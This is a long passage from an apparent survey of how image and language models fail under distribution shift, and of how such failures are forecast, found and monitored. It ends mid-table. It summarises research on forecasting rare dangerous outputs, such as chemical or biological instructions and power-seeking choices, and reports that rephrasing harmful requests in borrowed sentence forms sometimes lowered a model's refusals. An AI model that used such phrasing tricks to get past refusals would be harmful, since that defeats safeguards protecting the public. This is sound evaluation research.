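One assumption is that a new model will lose accuracy in the same way as earlier models did. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested it with more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They measured each model's accuracy on an in-distribution test and on a shifted one, and found that the results often fell almost exactly on a line:

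Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a = 0.768 and b = −0.287 for CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. With these values, a model with 90% accuracy on the original test should score about 76% on the new one, and a model with 95% about 84%.

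R² measures the fit as the share of the variation that the line explains. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2, 0.996 for a new ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. On several of these shifts, changing model size, training length or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

The relation fails on other shifts. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds cannot fully explain it. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the fit was looser for both (R² of 0.88 and 0.54). A line fitted to models trained from scratch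 could therefore give a wrong forecast for a pretrained model.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a model in which each class follows a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and the spread by γ, and moves the means in a random direction. A linear classifier's results then lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and the possible deviation from that line shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the classifier. As in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a random shift does little harm, but the relation can break down if an attacker who knows the models chooses the direction.

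The relationship between models' accuracy on ordinary and shifted data can also break down when the shift changes the shape of the data's covariance. Adding equal noise in every direction to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, but noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. This could be because models differ in how much they rely on features that vary little in natural images. Equal noise would obscure those features first, so it would harm some models much more than others with the same ordinary accuracy.

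Forecasting with the line requires labelled data from the new setting to find a and b. With such data, it is simpler to test the model directly. A random sample of 400 labelled cases estimates an accuracy of 80% to within about four percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

### Agreement between models

Baek and colleagues estimated the line without labels from the new setting. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on ordinary data and on shifted data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same a and b. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to forecast a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data.

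A refined version also uses how often each pair of models agrees in the new setting. The fitted line then gives the average of the two models' transformed accuracies there. With at least three models, these averages determine each model's accuracy. A developer with only one network can use copies saved at different points in its training, which gave mean errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on the new ImageNet test set.

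The method also includes a check on its own reliability. If the agreement figures do not fall on a line, the accuracy figures probably don't either, and the forecast should not be trusted much. On Camelyon17, the R² was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, so the check would have flagged the forecast as unreliable. The check is less useful for catching small errors. On CIFAR-10.2, both lines fitted almost perfectly, but the agreement line was steeper, with a slope of 0.839 against 0.768. For a model with 95% ordinary accuracy, the agreement line forecasts about 88%, while the accuracy line gives about 84%. The slopes and intercepts match only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why.

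Models can agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake, so a forecast based on agreement is too optimistic when they share a shortcut. If every copy of the invented hospital classifier follows the scanner marker, the copies agree on all patients at both hospitals, although they are far less accurate at the second. In experiments, *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without a spurious correlation but was higher than accuracy with one.

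### Confidence thresholds

Garg and colleagues' own method needs only one model. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples from the training source that fall below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The forecast accuracy is the share of new inputs above the threshold. If a network is 90% accurate on the held-out images, 10% of them must fall below the threshold. If 25% of the images from a new hospital fall below it, the forecast accuracy there is 75%. The method can also use entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities, instead of confidence.

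Garg and colleagues report mean errors of 0.4 to 5.8 points on most of their collections, but 7.1 points on a set of online comments. The errors were much larger when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of the same classes, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. In four such tests, the entropy version's mean errors were 6.6 to 18.3 points, even after they adjusted the probabilities on held-out data. It still did better than the alternatives they tried.

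Baek and colleagues compared the threshold method with their refined agreement method. The table gives the mean errors in percentage points and the R² of the agreement line.

| Shifted data | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
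| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Both methods work well on the mild shifts and worse on the last two shifts, where a forecast would be most useful. On the wildlife photographs, averaging the models' confidences gave an error of 4.46 points, lower than either method's.

The hospital classifier shows how the threshold method can fail. Its confidence is 99% when the marker and the body sign agree and 77% when they conflict. At the first hospital, they conflict in 18.5% of patients and the error rate is 5%. To match that error rate, the method counts 27% of the conflicted patients as errors, chosen at random because they all have the same confidence. At the second hospital, half of all patients are conflicted, so the method forecasts an error rate of 13.5%, or 86.5% accuracy. The true accuracy is 50%. The unlabelled scans show that conflicts have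 become more common, but not that the marker no longer predicts the disease.

### When better test scores go with worse results elsewhere

Models with better ordinary test scores sometimes do worse in a new setting, so choosing the model with the best score, as accuracy on the line suggests, can be a mistake. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten pretrained networks for Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the training hospitals usually had lower accuracy at the new one.

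Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared, because differences between the networks were larger than the trend within each one. Studies that keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy discard those that could reveal a trade-off.

The normally retrained models covered only a narrow range of ordinary accuracy. The trend was much clearer among models that Teney and colleagues had deliberately trained to differ, but few developers would deploy such models. However, Teney and colleagues also used ordinary training methods on five further datasets and found inverse relations to varying degrees on four, including Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. They say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse relations occur in practice.

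Teney and colleagues also prove that an inverse relation can arise in a linear model. If a spurious feature changes enough between settings, adding it to the model lowers the error in the old setting and raises it in the new one. Adding the marker to the body sign has this effect in the hospital example. They expect a positive relation for mild shifts and an inverse one for some larger shifts, in which more of the useful features become misleading. This ordering is informal, and a developer would need to know the size of the shift in advance to use it.

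*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, combined with nuisance features that are irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. The paper proves a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions. A likely reason for the negative correlation is that a model can fit wrong labels by using irrelevant details of the training examples, and these details change in the new setting. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, fitting wrong labels similarly made the network vulnerable to tiny changes.

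#### Failures that the average hides

Even when accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on a shifted test clearly rise together, accuracy on some group of the shifted inputs can fall. Suppose a shifted test set has 900 typical images and 100 unusual ones. One model is right on 80% of the typical images and 60% of the unusual ones, or 78% overall. A second model, with a better score on the ordinary test, is right on 90% and 30%, or 84% overall. Anyone who saw only the overall figures would choose the second model, although it is half as accurate on the unusual images.

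Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test collections for such groups. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to data from another. His algorithm, OODSelect, picked out the examples that the models with the best ordinary accuracy tended to get wrong. The groups were semantically coherent, which makes them less likely to be a chance result of searching many examples.

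Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote that the positive relation is "often" an artifact of mixing different kinds of examples, but in the abstract of the conference version they wrote only that it can be. Even the weaker claim shows that a good average forecast does not rule out a serious shortcut. But OODSelect needs labels from the new setting, so it is easier to use for explaining a past failure than for forecasting one.

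Labelled examples from a vulnerable group help only if there are enough of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts. The corrected models' validation scores, averaged over groups, substantially overestimated their test scores, and on one version of a celebrity portrait dataset, relying on these scores led to choosing a worse model. If the validation data contain only two examples from a minority group, a developer who tries many settings may well find a model that gets both right by luck.

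### Forecasting rare failures

A model can also fail after deployment because it receives far more inputs than its developer tested, even if the inputs are of the same kind. Developers typically test large language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the deployed models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a behaviour that never appeared in the test will appear at that scale.

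Their method uses the fact that a language model's output is partly random. A query that gets a refusal once might get a dangerous answer in one attempt out of 10,000. Jones and colleagues call this chance p the query's elicitation probability and convert it into a score,

ψ = −log( −log p )

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory (the mathematics of the largest values in a sample) suggests that for high scores

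log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer. In the table's invented example, that factor is two thirds.

| Rarity of the query | Chance of the bad output on each attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
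| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Even queries with a low chance of producing a bad output matter in large numbers. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%. A test of 1,000 such queries, with one answer each, would almost certainly show no failures. That result would limit how high the failure rate can be, but it would not show how close the model came to failing.

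Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on the company's models. In the main experiments, they estimated the chance that a model would reveal how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used up to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest such chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases. The mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had a mean error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

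The simpler method also underestimated the risk more often, 72% of the time compared with 34% for the tail method. Overestimating is usually safer, but Jones and colleagues note that in one application the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. The mean error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions, but these answers may not reflect how the model behaves in open-ended use.

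The largest deployments in these tests were a thousand times the size of the evaluation, so forecasts for billions of queries are still untested. The method also fits a line to only ten scores, and the test may contain no queries from the extreme tail. Above all, the method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it addresses failures caused by scale but not those caused by distribution shift. In the hospital example, scanning a million more patients from the first site would not show how often the marker is wrong at the second. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real queries during deployment, which would make them less sensitive to shifts, though attackers could still change their queries in response to the model.

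### Forecasting an average and forecasting which inputs will fail

A forecast can predict a model's average accuracy exactly without identifying which inputs the model gets wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that their threshold method predicts accuracy correctly in a simple task with one dependable feature and one spurious feature. Suppose the dependable feature always points to the true label, with its strength spread evenly between 0.2 and 4.2, while the spurious feature has strength 1 and points the wrong way in 10% of cases. A classifier that adds the two is wrong when the spurious feature points the wrong way and the dependable feature is weaker than 1, which happens in 2% of cases.

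The least confident 2% of cases therefore fall below the threshold. In these cases the features conflict and the dependable feature has a strength between 0.6 and 1.4. The model classifies half of them correctly, and half of the actual errors lie above the threshold, because in those cases the spurious feature outweighs the dependable one by a wide margin. These two mistakes cancel, so if the features conflict in half of the cases in a new setting, the method correctly forecasts 90% accuracy. But a doctor who checked only the cases below the threshold would still miss half the errors.

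This balance depends on how widely the dependable feature's strength varies. If its strength never exceeds 1.2 in the new setting, fewer correct cases fall below the threshold. With conflicts in half of the cases, the forecast is then 70%, but the true accuracy is 60%.

For the hospital classifier, the threshold method overestimates accuracy at the second hospital by more than 36 points, but low confidence is a good guide to which patients the classifier gets wrong. It misdiagnoses 4,250 of the 5,000 patients whose marker and body sign conflict. If doctors diagnosed all 5,000, the classifier would be right for 85% of the remaining patients.

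Low confidence gives this warning only if the model has learned both features. A model that uses only the marker is equally confident about every patient, whether its prediction is right or wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a study of false statements by language models, cites earlier work in which many detectors of unfamiliar inputs fail because the model stays highly confident in a wrong answer when a strong shortcut is present.

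## Can unknown failures be found beforehand or noticed as they happen?

Developers cannot tell from a forecast of average accuracy which inputs a model will get wrong. Before release, they can search for groups of inputs on which the model fails, and afterward they can monitor it for signs of trouble.

### Grouping the errors a model already makes

Slice discovery sorts a model's errors into groups, called slices, that a person can describe, such as "stop signs in snow". A slice is worth reporting if the model does clearly worse on it than on the data as a whole and if its members have something recognisable in common.

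Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, look for slices in three steps. First, a network such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers z, so that images with similar content get similar lists. Second, a statistical model divides the images into groups. For an image with true label y and predicted label ŷ, the score for belonging to group j is

P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

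The factor with z is large when the image resembles the rest of the group. The last two factors are large when the image's labels are typical of the group, so images with the same kind of mistake tend to be grouped together. A larger γ gives more weight to the mistakes and less to the content. Third, the method compares each group with thousands of phrases that CLIP has also turned into numbers and uses the closest phrase as the group's description.

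To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a model that did badly on a known slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some settings the slice came from a shortcut, because the label was correlated with another attribute in the training data. On these slices in natural images, a simple baseline that sorts images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's grouping. This makes sense for a bird detector that relies on the sky. It would report birds in skies that have none and miss birds with no sky behind them, so sorting by type of error already separates the two groups.

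At the invented hospital with the scanner marker, all 500 of the classifier's errors are on patients with a misleading marker, and a good slice discovery method could find that group before a second hospital bought the classifier. If the marker had matched the diagnosis in every patient, a classifier that followed it would have made no errors at the first hospital, and the method would have had nothing to group. Errors on the training data are little help because networks usually fit that data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give developers a false sense of security.

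Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe errors using the features of an adversarially trained network, since people find these easier to recognise. For each class, they pick the 20 features that are most informative about whether the network being examined is wrong. They then fit a small decision tree that splits the images by feature strength.

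An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled 31% of purses overall, but 42% of those in which a feature resembling a buckle was weak. The error rate for the remaining purses, calculated from these figures and the share of errors in the weak group, was about 21%. When the network labelled a dog as a Rhodesian ridgeback, it was wrong 32% of the time if a feature resembling a dog collar was weak and about 16% of the time otherwise.

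These are correlations, and purses without a buckle may be harder to recognise for other reasons. The method is also limited because it relies on the robust network's features, which largely leave out the brittle patterns an ordinary network uses. It can describe a failure caused by a missing collar, but probably not one caused by a change to a faint texture.

### Do the groups help people predict errors?

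In a study by Singla and colleagues, all 14 practitioners could describe at least one of the two groups of images they saw, but nobody checked the descriptions against new images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues made this check. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a network often missed an object, and asked them to describe where it does badly. One description was "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

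| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random sample of errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random sample was statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues could test only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the others matched too few photographs.

Students' descriptions were no more reliable when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods. This is probably because the methods select for errors. One of them could assemble 20 missed stop signs in snow even if the network recognised most snowy stop signs. All three students who saw a group gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

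If a description from slice discovery is wrong, a company that acts on it might waste money collecting thousands of snowy photographs it does not need, or retrain the model in a way that makes it worse on other groups. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends treating the description as a hypothesis, gathering all the examples that fit it, and then measuring the error rate on them.

Newer methods produce more informative groups. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses the reports and records that accompany medical images, which could expose a shortcut tied to a scanner if the records name the scanner. *CB-SLICE* (2026) distinguishes slices in which the model misidentifies a concept from slices in which it identifies every concept correctly but meets a rare combination. It requires a list of concepts and leaves the handling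 of incomplete lists to future work. There is little evidence that such improvements help people. *HiBug2* (2025) reports a user study that asked four practitioners which tool they preferred but did not test their predictions.

### Making new test cases

Another approach is to look for failures outside the existing test set. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses the language model GPT-3 to suggest descriptions of groups of pictures that the tested model might get wrong. CLIP then finds matching pictures in a collection of billions, a person marks the ones the tested model gets wrong, and the next round looks for more pictures like those. Groups that users found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as groups from automatic clustering.

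Other tools generate the test images. In *DILLEMA* (2025), one model describes an image in words, a language model changes a detail of the description, and an image generator draws the new scene while keeping the layout. A change to the input can also change the correct answer. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, filters out changes that probably alter the answer. It tests four versions of each case: the original, a changed image, a changed question, and both changes together. A failure counts as joint only if neither change causes it alone.

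Across eight models, an automatic judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures, and human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed cases, so up to about one reported failure in nine was spurious. The four-way comparison also rejected 22.5% of the candidate joint failures. A test of the combination alone would have reported these rejected cases as failures.

These tools still need someone to decide what to vary. *FuzzingRL* (2026) generates its questions from a preset list of 24 kinds of ability. Training the model that writes the questions reduces this dependence somewhat. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a model rewarded for causing failures found 126, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that no other method had. But a second model has to recognise each failure, so the search cannot detect mistakes that the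 second model also makes.

All these searches therefore need either examples on which the model already fails or a guess about what to change. An adversarial attack needs no known failures, but somebody still has to choose the permitted changes Δ. At Mount Sinai, nobody had thought to test for reversed black and white, and a generator would have tested it only if its designers had listed that change or its language model had generated it.

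### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Monitoring looks for failures that search before deployment missed, and its simplest form checks each input as it arrives. One common check measures how far the input's representation is from those of the training data. Another flags the input if the model's confidence falls below a threshold.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither check measures what users want to know. A network trained to separate trucks from cars need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares some features with trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. In one experiment, they tested whether distances in the representation of a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks could reveal pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, hardly better than chance.

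They also tested confidence checks on 14 ImageNet networks, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, over 92% of the unfamiliar examples passed.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a clinic processes 10,000 scans a month, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the check performs as it did on ImageNet. It flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar scans, or 495, and at most 40 of the unfamiliar ones. Fewer than one alarm in 13 is correct, and the check misses at least 60 unfamiliar scans. False alarms are also more likely for some kinds of familiar input. Li and colleagues found that ordinary photographs showing several objects get low confidence because more than one label could be correct.

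Larger networks are better at detecting unfamiliar images, but the improvement is slow when those images resemble the training data. To estimate the best result any distance-based check could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor could do. Even for the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUC was more than five points below perfect. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers helped with many kinds of unfamiliar object, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with an altered appearance. That makes it a poor choice for a hospital that wants the model to work with a new scanner.

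### Why fragile features defeat confidence checks

The hospital example is harder still because the training data included every combination of marker and body sign. Nothing about an individual scan is unfamiliar, so a confidence check can react only to how often the marker and body sign conflict. We can calculate how strongly it reacts.

Half the patients are ill, so the odds start out even. The marker is right in 95% of cases at the first hospital, which gives odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, in favour of the diagnosis it indicates. The body sign is right in 85% of cases and gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67 to 1. The two are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, so the odds multiply when they agree and divide when they conflict:

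agreement: 19 × 5.67 = 108 to 1, a confidence of 99.1%

conflict: 19 / 5.67 = 3.35 to 1, a confidence of 77.0%

Marker and body sign agree in 81.5% of patients at the first hospital and in 50% at the second, where the marker is unrelated to the disease. The average confidence is therefore

first hospital: 0.815 × 99.1% + 0.185 × 77.0% = 95%

second hospital: 0.5 × 99.1% + 0.5 × 77.0% = 88%

At the first hospital, the classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. At the second, its confidence falls by 7 points while its accuracy falls by 45 points, to 50%. The classifier still treats the marker as 19-to-1 evidence, although the marker is now uninformative.

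The smaller drop could still trigger an alarm, since 50 patients are enough to distinguish an average of 88% from one of 95% quite reliably. But the same drop can occur without any change in accuracy. Suppose a third hospital has the same marker arrangement as the first, but its old scanner shows the body sign so poorly that the sign matches the diagnosis only half the time.

| | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
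|---|---|---|---|
| Marker is right | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Body sign is right | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| The two conflict | 18.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | 95% |

The marker and the body sign occur in the same combinations, equally often, at the second and third hospitals, so a monitor that receives only these features and the classifier's outputs cannot distinguish the two hospitals. An alarm at both would be false at the third, while no alarm at either would miss a failure in half of the second hospital's patients. If the classifier had learned only the marker, there would be no drop to detect.

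Even where the classifier works well, sending low-confidence cases to a doctor leads to many unnecessary reviews and misses some errors. At the first hospital, doctors would review the 1,850 patients with conflicting features and catch 425 errors, so 1,425 of the reviews would be unnecessary. They would miss the other 75 errors, which have a confidence of 99.1% because both features point to the wrong diagnosis.

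A confidence check can be useless against a deliberate attack. When there are only two labels, an attack that maximizes the loss also pushes the probability of the wrong label toward 100%, so a successful attack may leave the network more confident than before.

### Alarms for falling accuracy

Some monitors check a whole batch of inputs and try to raise an alarm only when accuracy has dropped. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) train a small model on held-out labelled data to estimate, from confidence and similar signals, the probability that each prediction is right. They compare the average estimate for new inputs with the average for the original test data. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data support the claim that accuracy has fallen by no more than a chosen margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On a collection of satellite images with shifts in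 time and place, it detected every drop of more than three percentage points.

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities, like any estimate made without labels, depend on an assumption about how the new data differ. That assumption fails at the second hospital. The filter would estimate a drop of 7 points there, so with enough scans it would mark the classifier as suitable for a user who tolerates a 10-point drop.

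*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between predictions instead. Its method, D3M, learns a range of plausible final layers for one network. It draws sets of alternative predictions from that range and records the highest rate at which any set differs from the network's own predictions. D3M raises an alarm if this rate is higher on a batch of new inputs than on 90% of comparable batches of familiar data. The table shows how often D3M detected known drops in accuracy, compared with an ordinary ensemble of networks and with Detectron, an earlier method that retrains networks to disagree.

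| New data | Inputs per batch | Ensemble | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 50 | 64% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 68% | 83% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 14% | 97% | 89% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 82% | 96% | 99% |

Disagreement is clearly informative about accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, where the pictures differ only subtly from the originals, the five other methods detected the drop in accuracy in at most 12% of batches of 50, about the rate of false alarms. Unlike Detectron, D3M needs no training data after release, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50 heart patients.

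D3M also avoided some unnecessary alarms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, doing so less often than the alternatives. When they trained on adults aged 52 or younger and tested on other age groups, performance fell and all the methods detected the drop.

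However, the alternative final layers all use the same representation, so if it contains only the marker, none of them can use the body sign to make a different prediction. If it contains both, and the drawn predictions follow the classifier's stated probabilities, they would differ from the classifier's answers for an average of about 5% of patients at the first hospital and 12% at the other two. D3M would then have the same difficulty as a confidence check in telling the second hospital from the third.

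At a false alarm rate of 10% per batch, a hospital that checks one batch a day would also get about 36 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate each one and find nothing will eventually stop looking. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays or prevents real ones. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls this trade-off classic.

The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period of use. A second model estimates the main model's error on each input, and the alarm sounds when inputs with a high estimated error become clearly more common. The estimates can be crude. In tests on four tabular datasets, they explained less than 30% of the variation in error, yet the method still picked out 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors.

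Their guarantee assumes that inputs flagged by mistake do not become more common after release. If the second model flagged every patient with conflicting features, it would flag some patients the classifier was right about. They would make up 14.25% of all patients at the first hospital, 7.5% at the second and 47.5% at the third, where the assumption would fail and the alarm would be false. In practice, the method would probably reject this flag from the start, because the classifier is right about 77% of the cases it selects at the first hospital, and Amoukou and colleagues aim for less than 20%. They found only small violations of the assumption in their tests, but they created the shifts by removing groups of examples from the training data and gradually bringing them back, which differs from a marker losing its meaning.

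### What a few true labels add

A small number of confirmed diagnoses would reveal the failure, even though thousands of unlabelled scans cannot. Suppose each hospital checks 20 random patients and raises the alarm if the classifier misdiagnosed five or more of them. This rule detects the failure at the second hospital 99.4% of the time. At the first and third, where accuracy is 95%, it gives a false alarm in about 0.3% of checks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) provides a version for continuous monitoring that controls the false alarm rate under any kind of shift.

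Labels often arrive late, though. The hospital model that Nguyen and colleagues monitored predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so confirming that a patient has survived takes two weeks. Small samples also miss rare failures. If a shortcut causes the model to err on one patient in 100, a random check of 20 patients will include no such errors 82% of the time.

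## Do large language and multimodal models have the same weakness?

Large language models learn from text collected across much of the web, and vision-language models learn from images as well. Because this training data is so broad, fewer of the inputs the models receive after deployment are unlike anything in it. But the data is also too large for anyone to search by hand for misleading patterns, as Zech and colleagues could with their X-rays. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2, a family of openly documented language models, was trained on 3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading them at one token a second would take about 95,000 years. For closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, outsiders usually cannot even find out which collections of data the developer used.

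### What counts as a fragile feature in text

A language model also turns its input into numbers, so the definition of a feature carries over. The permitted changes Δ need a new definition, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by 4/255. Researchers use edits that should leave the correct answer unchanged, such as a synonym, a typing error or a new order for the answer options. A non-robust feature is then one that such an edit can cause to count against the right answer. Someone has to check that each edit preserves the answer, which is hardly necessary for tiny pixel changes.

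A language model could learn to use the position of the right answer as a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models asked to write multiple-choice questions seldom make "D" the correct option. A model trained on many such questions could learn to avoid D, although the study did not test this. The cue would be non-robust, because reordering the options would be enough to reverse it.

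### Sentence form in place of meaning

Shaib and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to recognise a subject from a sentence's form, meaning its sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or which genre a work belongs to, using a different sentence form for each kind of fact. They then asked for the facts in the usual form and in a form from another subject. In further versions they swapped in synonyms, antonyms or random words, or rephrased the sentence. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

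| Wording | Based on the usual form | Based on another subject's form |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Rephrased | 84% | 50% |

Antonyms changed the sentence's meaning but hardly affected the answers, while a new form cut accuracy by more than half. With the training wording, accuracy fell by 51 points for the smallest model and 54 for the largest, so greater size did not reduce the drop within this range.

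The experiment shows that models learn the link between form and subject when the data contain it. It is weaker evidence that they prefer form to meaning, because the researchers kept the wording neutral. Every sentence stated only that one thing was somehow associated with another, so apart from the name, the form was the best clue to which fact the model should give. Shaib and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in the controlled test, such nonsense seldom produced the right answer.

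Shaib and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing models, using tasks such as judging whether a message is positive or negative. They counted a sentence form as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time on familiar forms and 36% on unfamiliar ones. The method itself produces some of this gap, because a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on a near copy, whatever the reason. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data in question, and they tested no reasoning models. They also found that putting harmful requests into borrowed sentence forms made an OLMo-2 model refuse less often in some cases and more often in others.

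### The position of the right answer

A multiple-choice test score can hide a model's preference for certain answer positions. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% when the right answer is at A, B, C and D. If the right answers are spread evenly across the positions, it scores 75%, the same as a model that is 75% accurate at every position.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models with the right answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. It used about 14,000 English questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and a smaller set in four other languages. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points. None of the models used its extended reasoning mode.

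| Model | English, direct answer | English, after five sample questions | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
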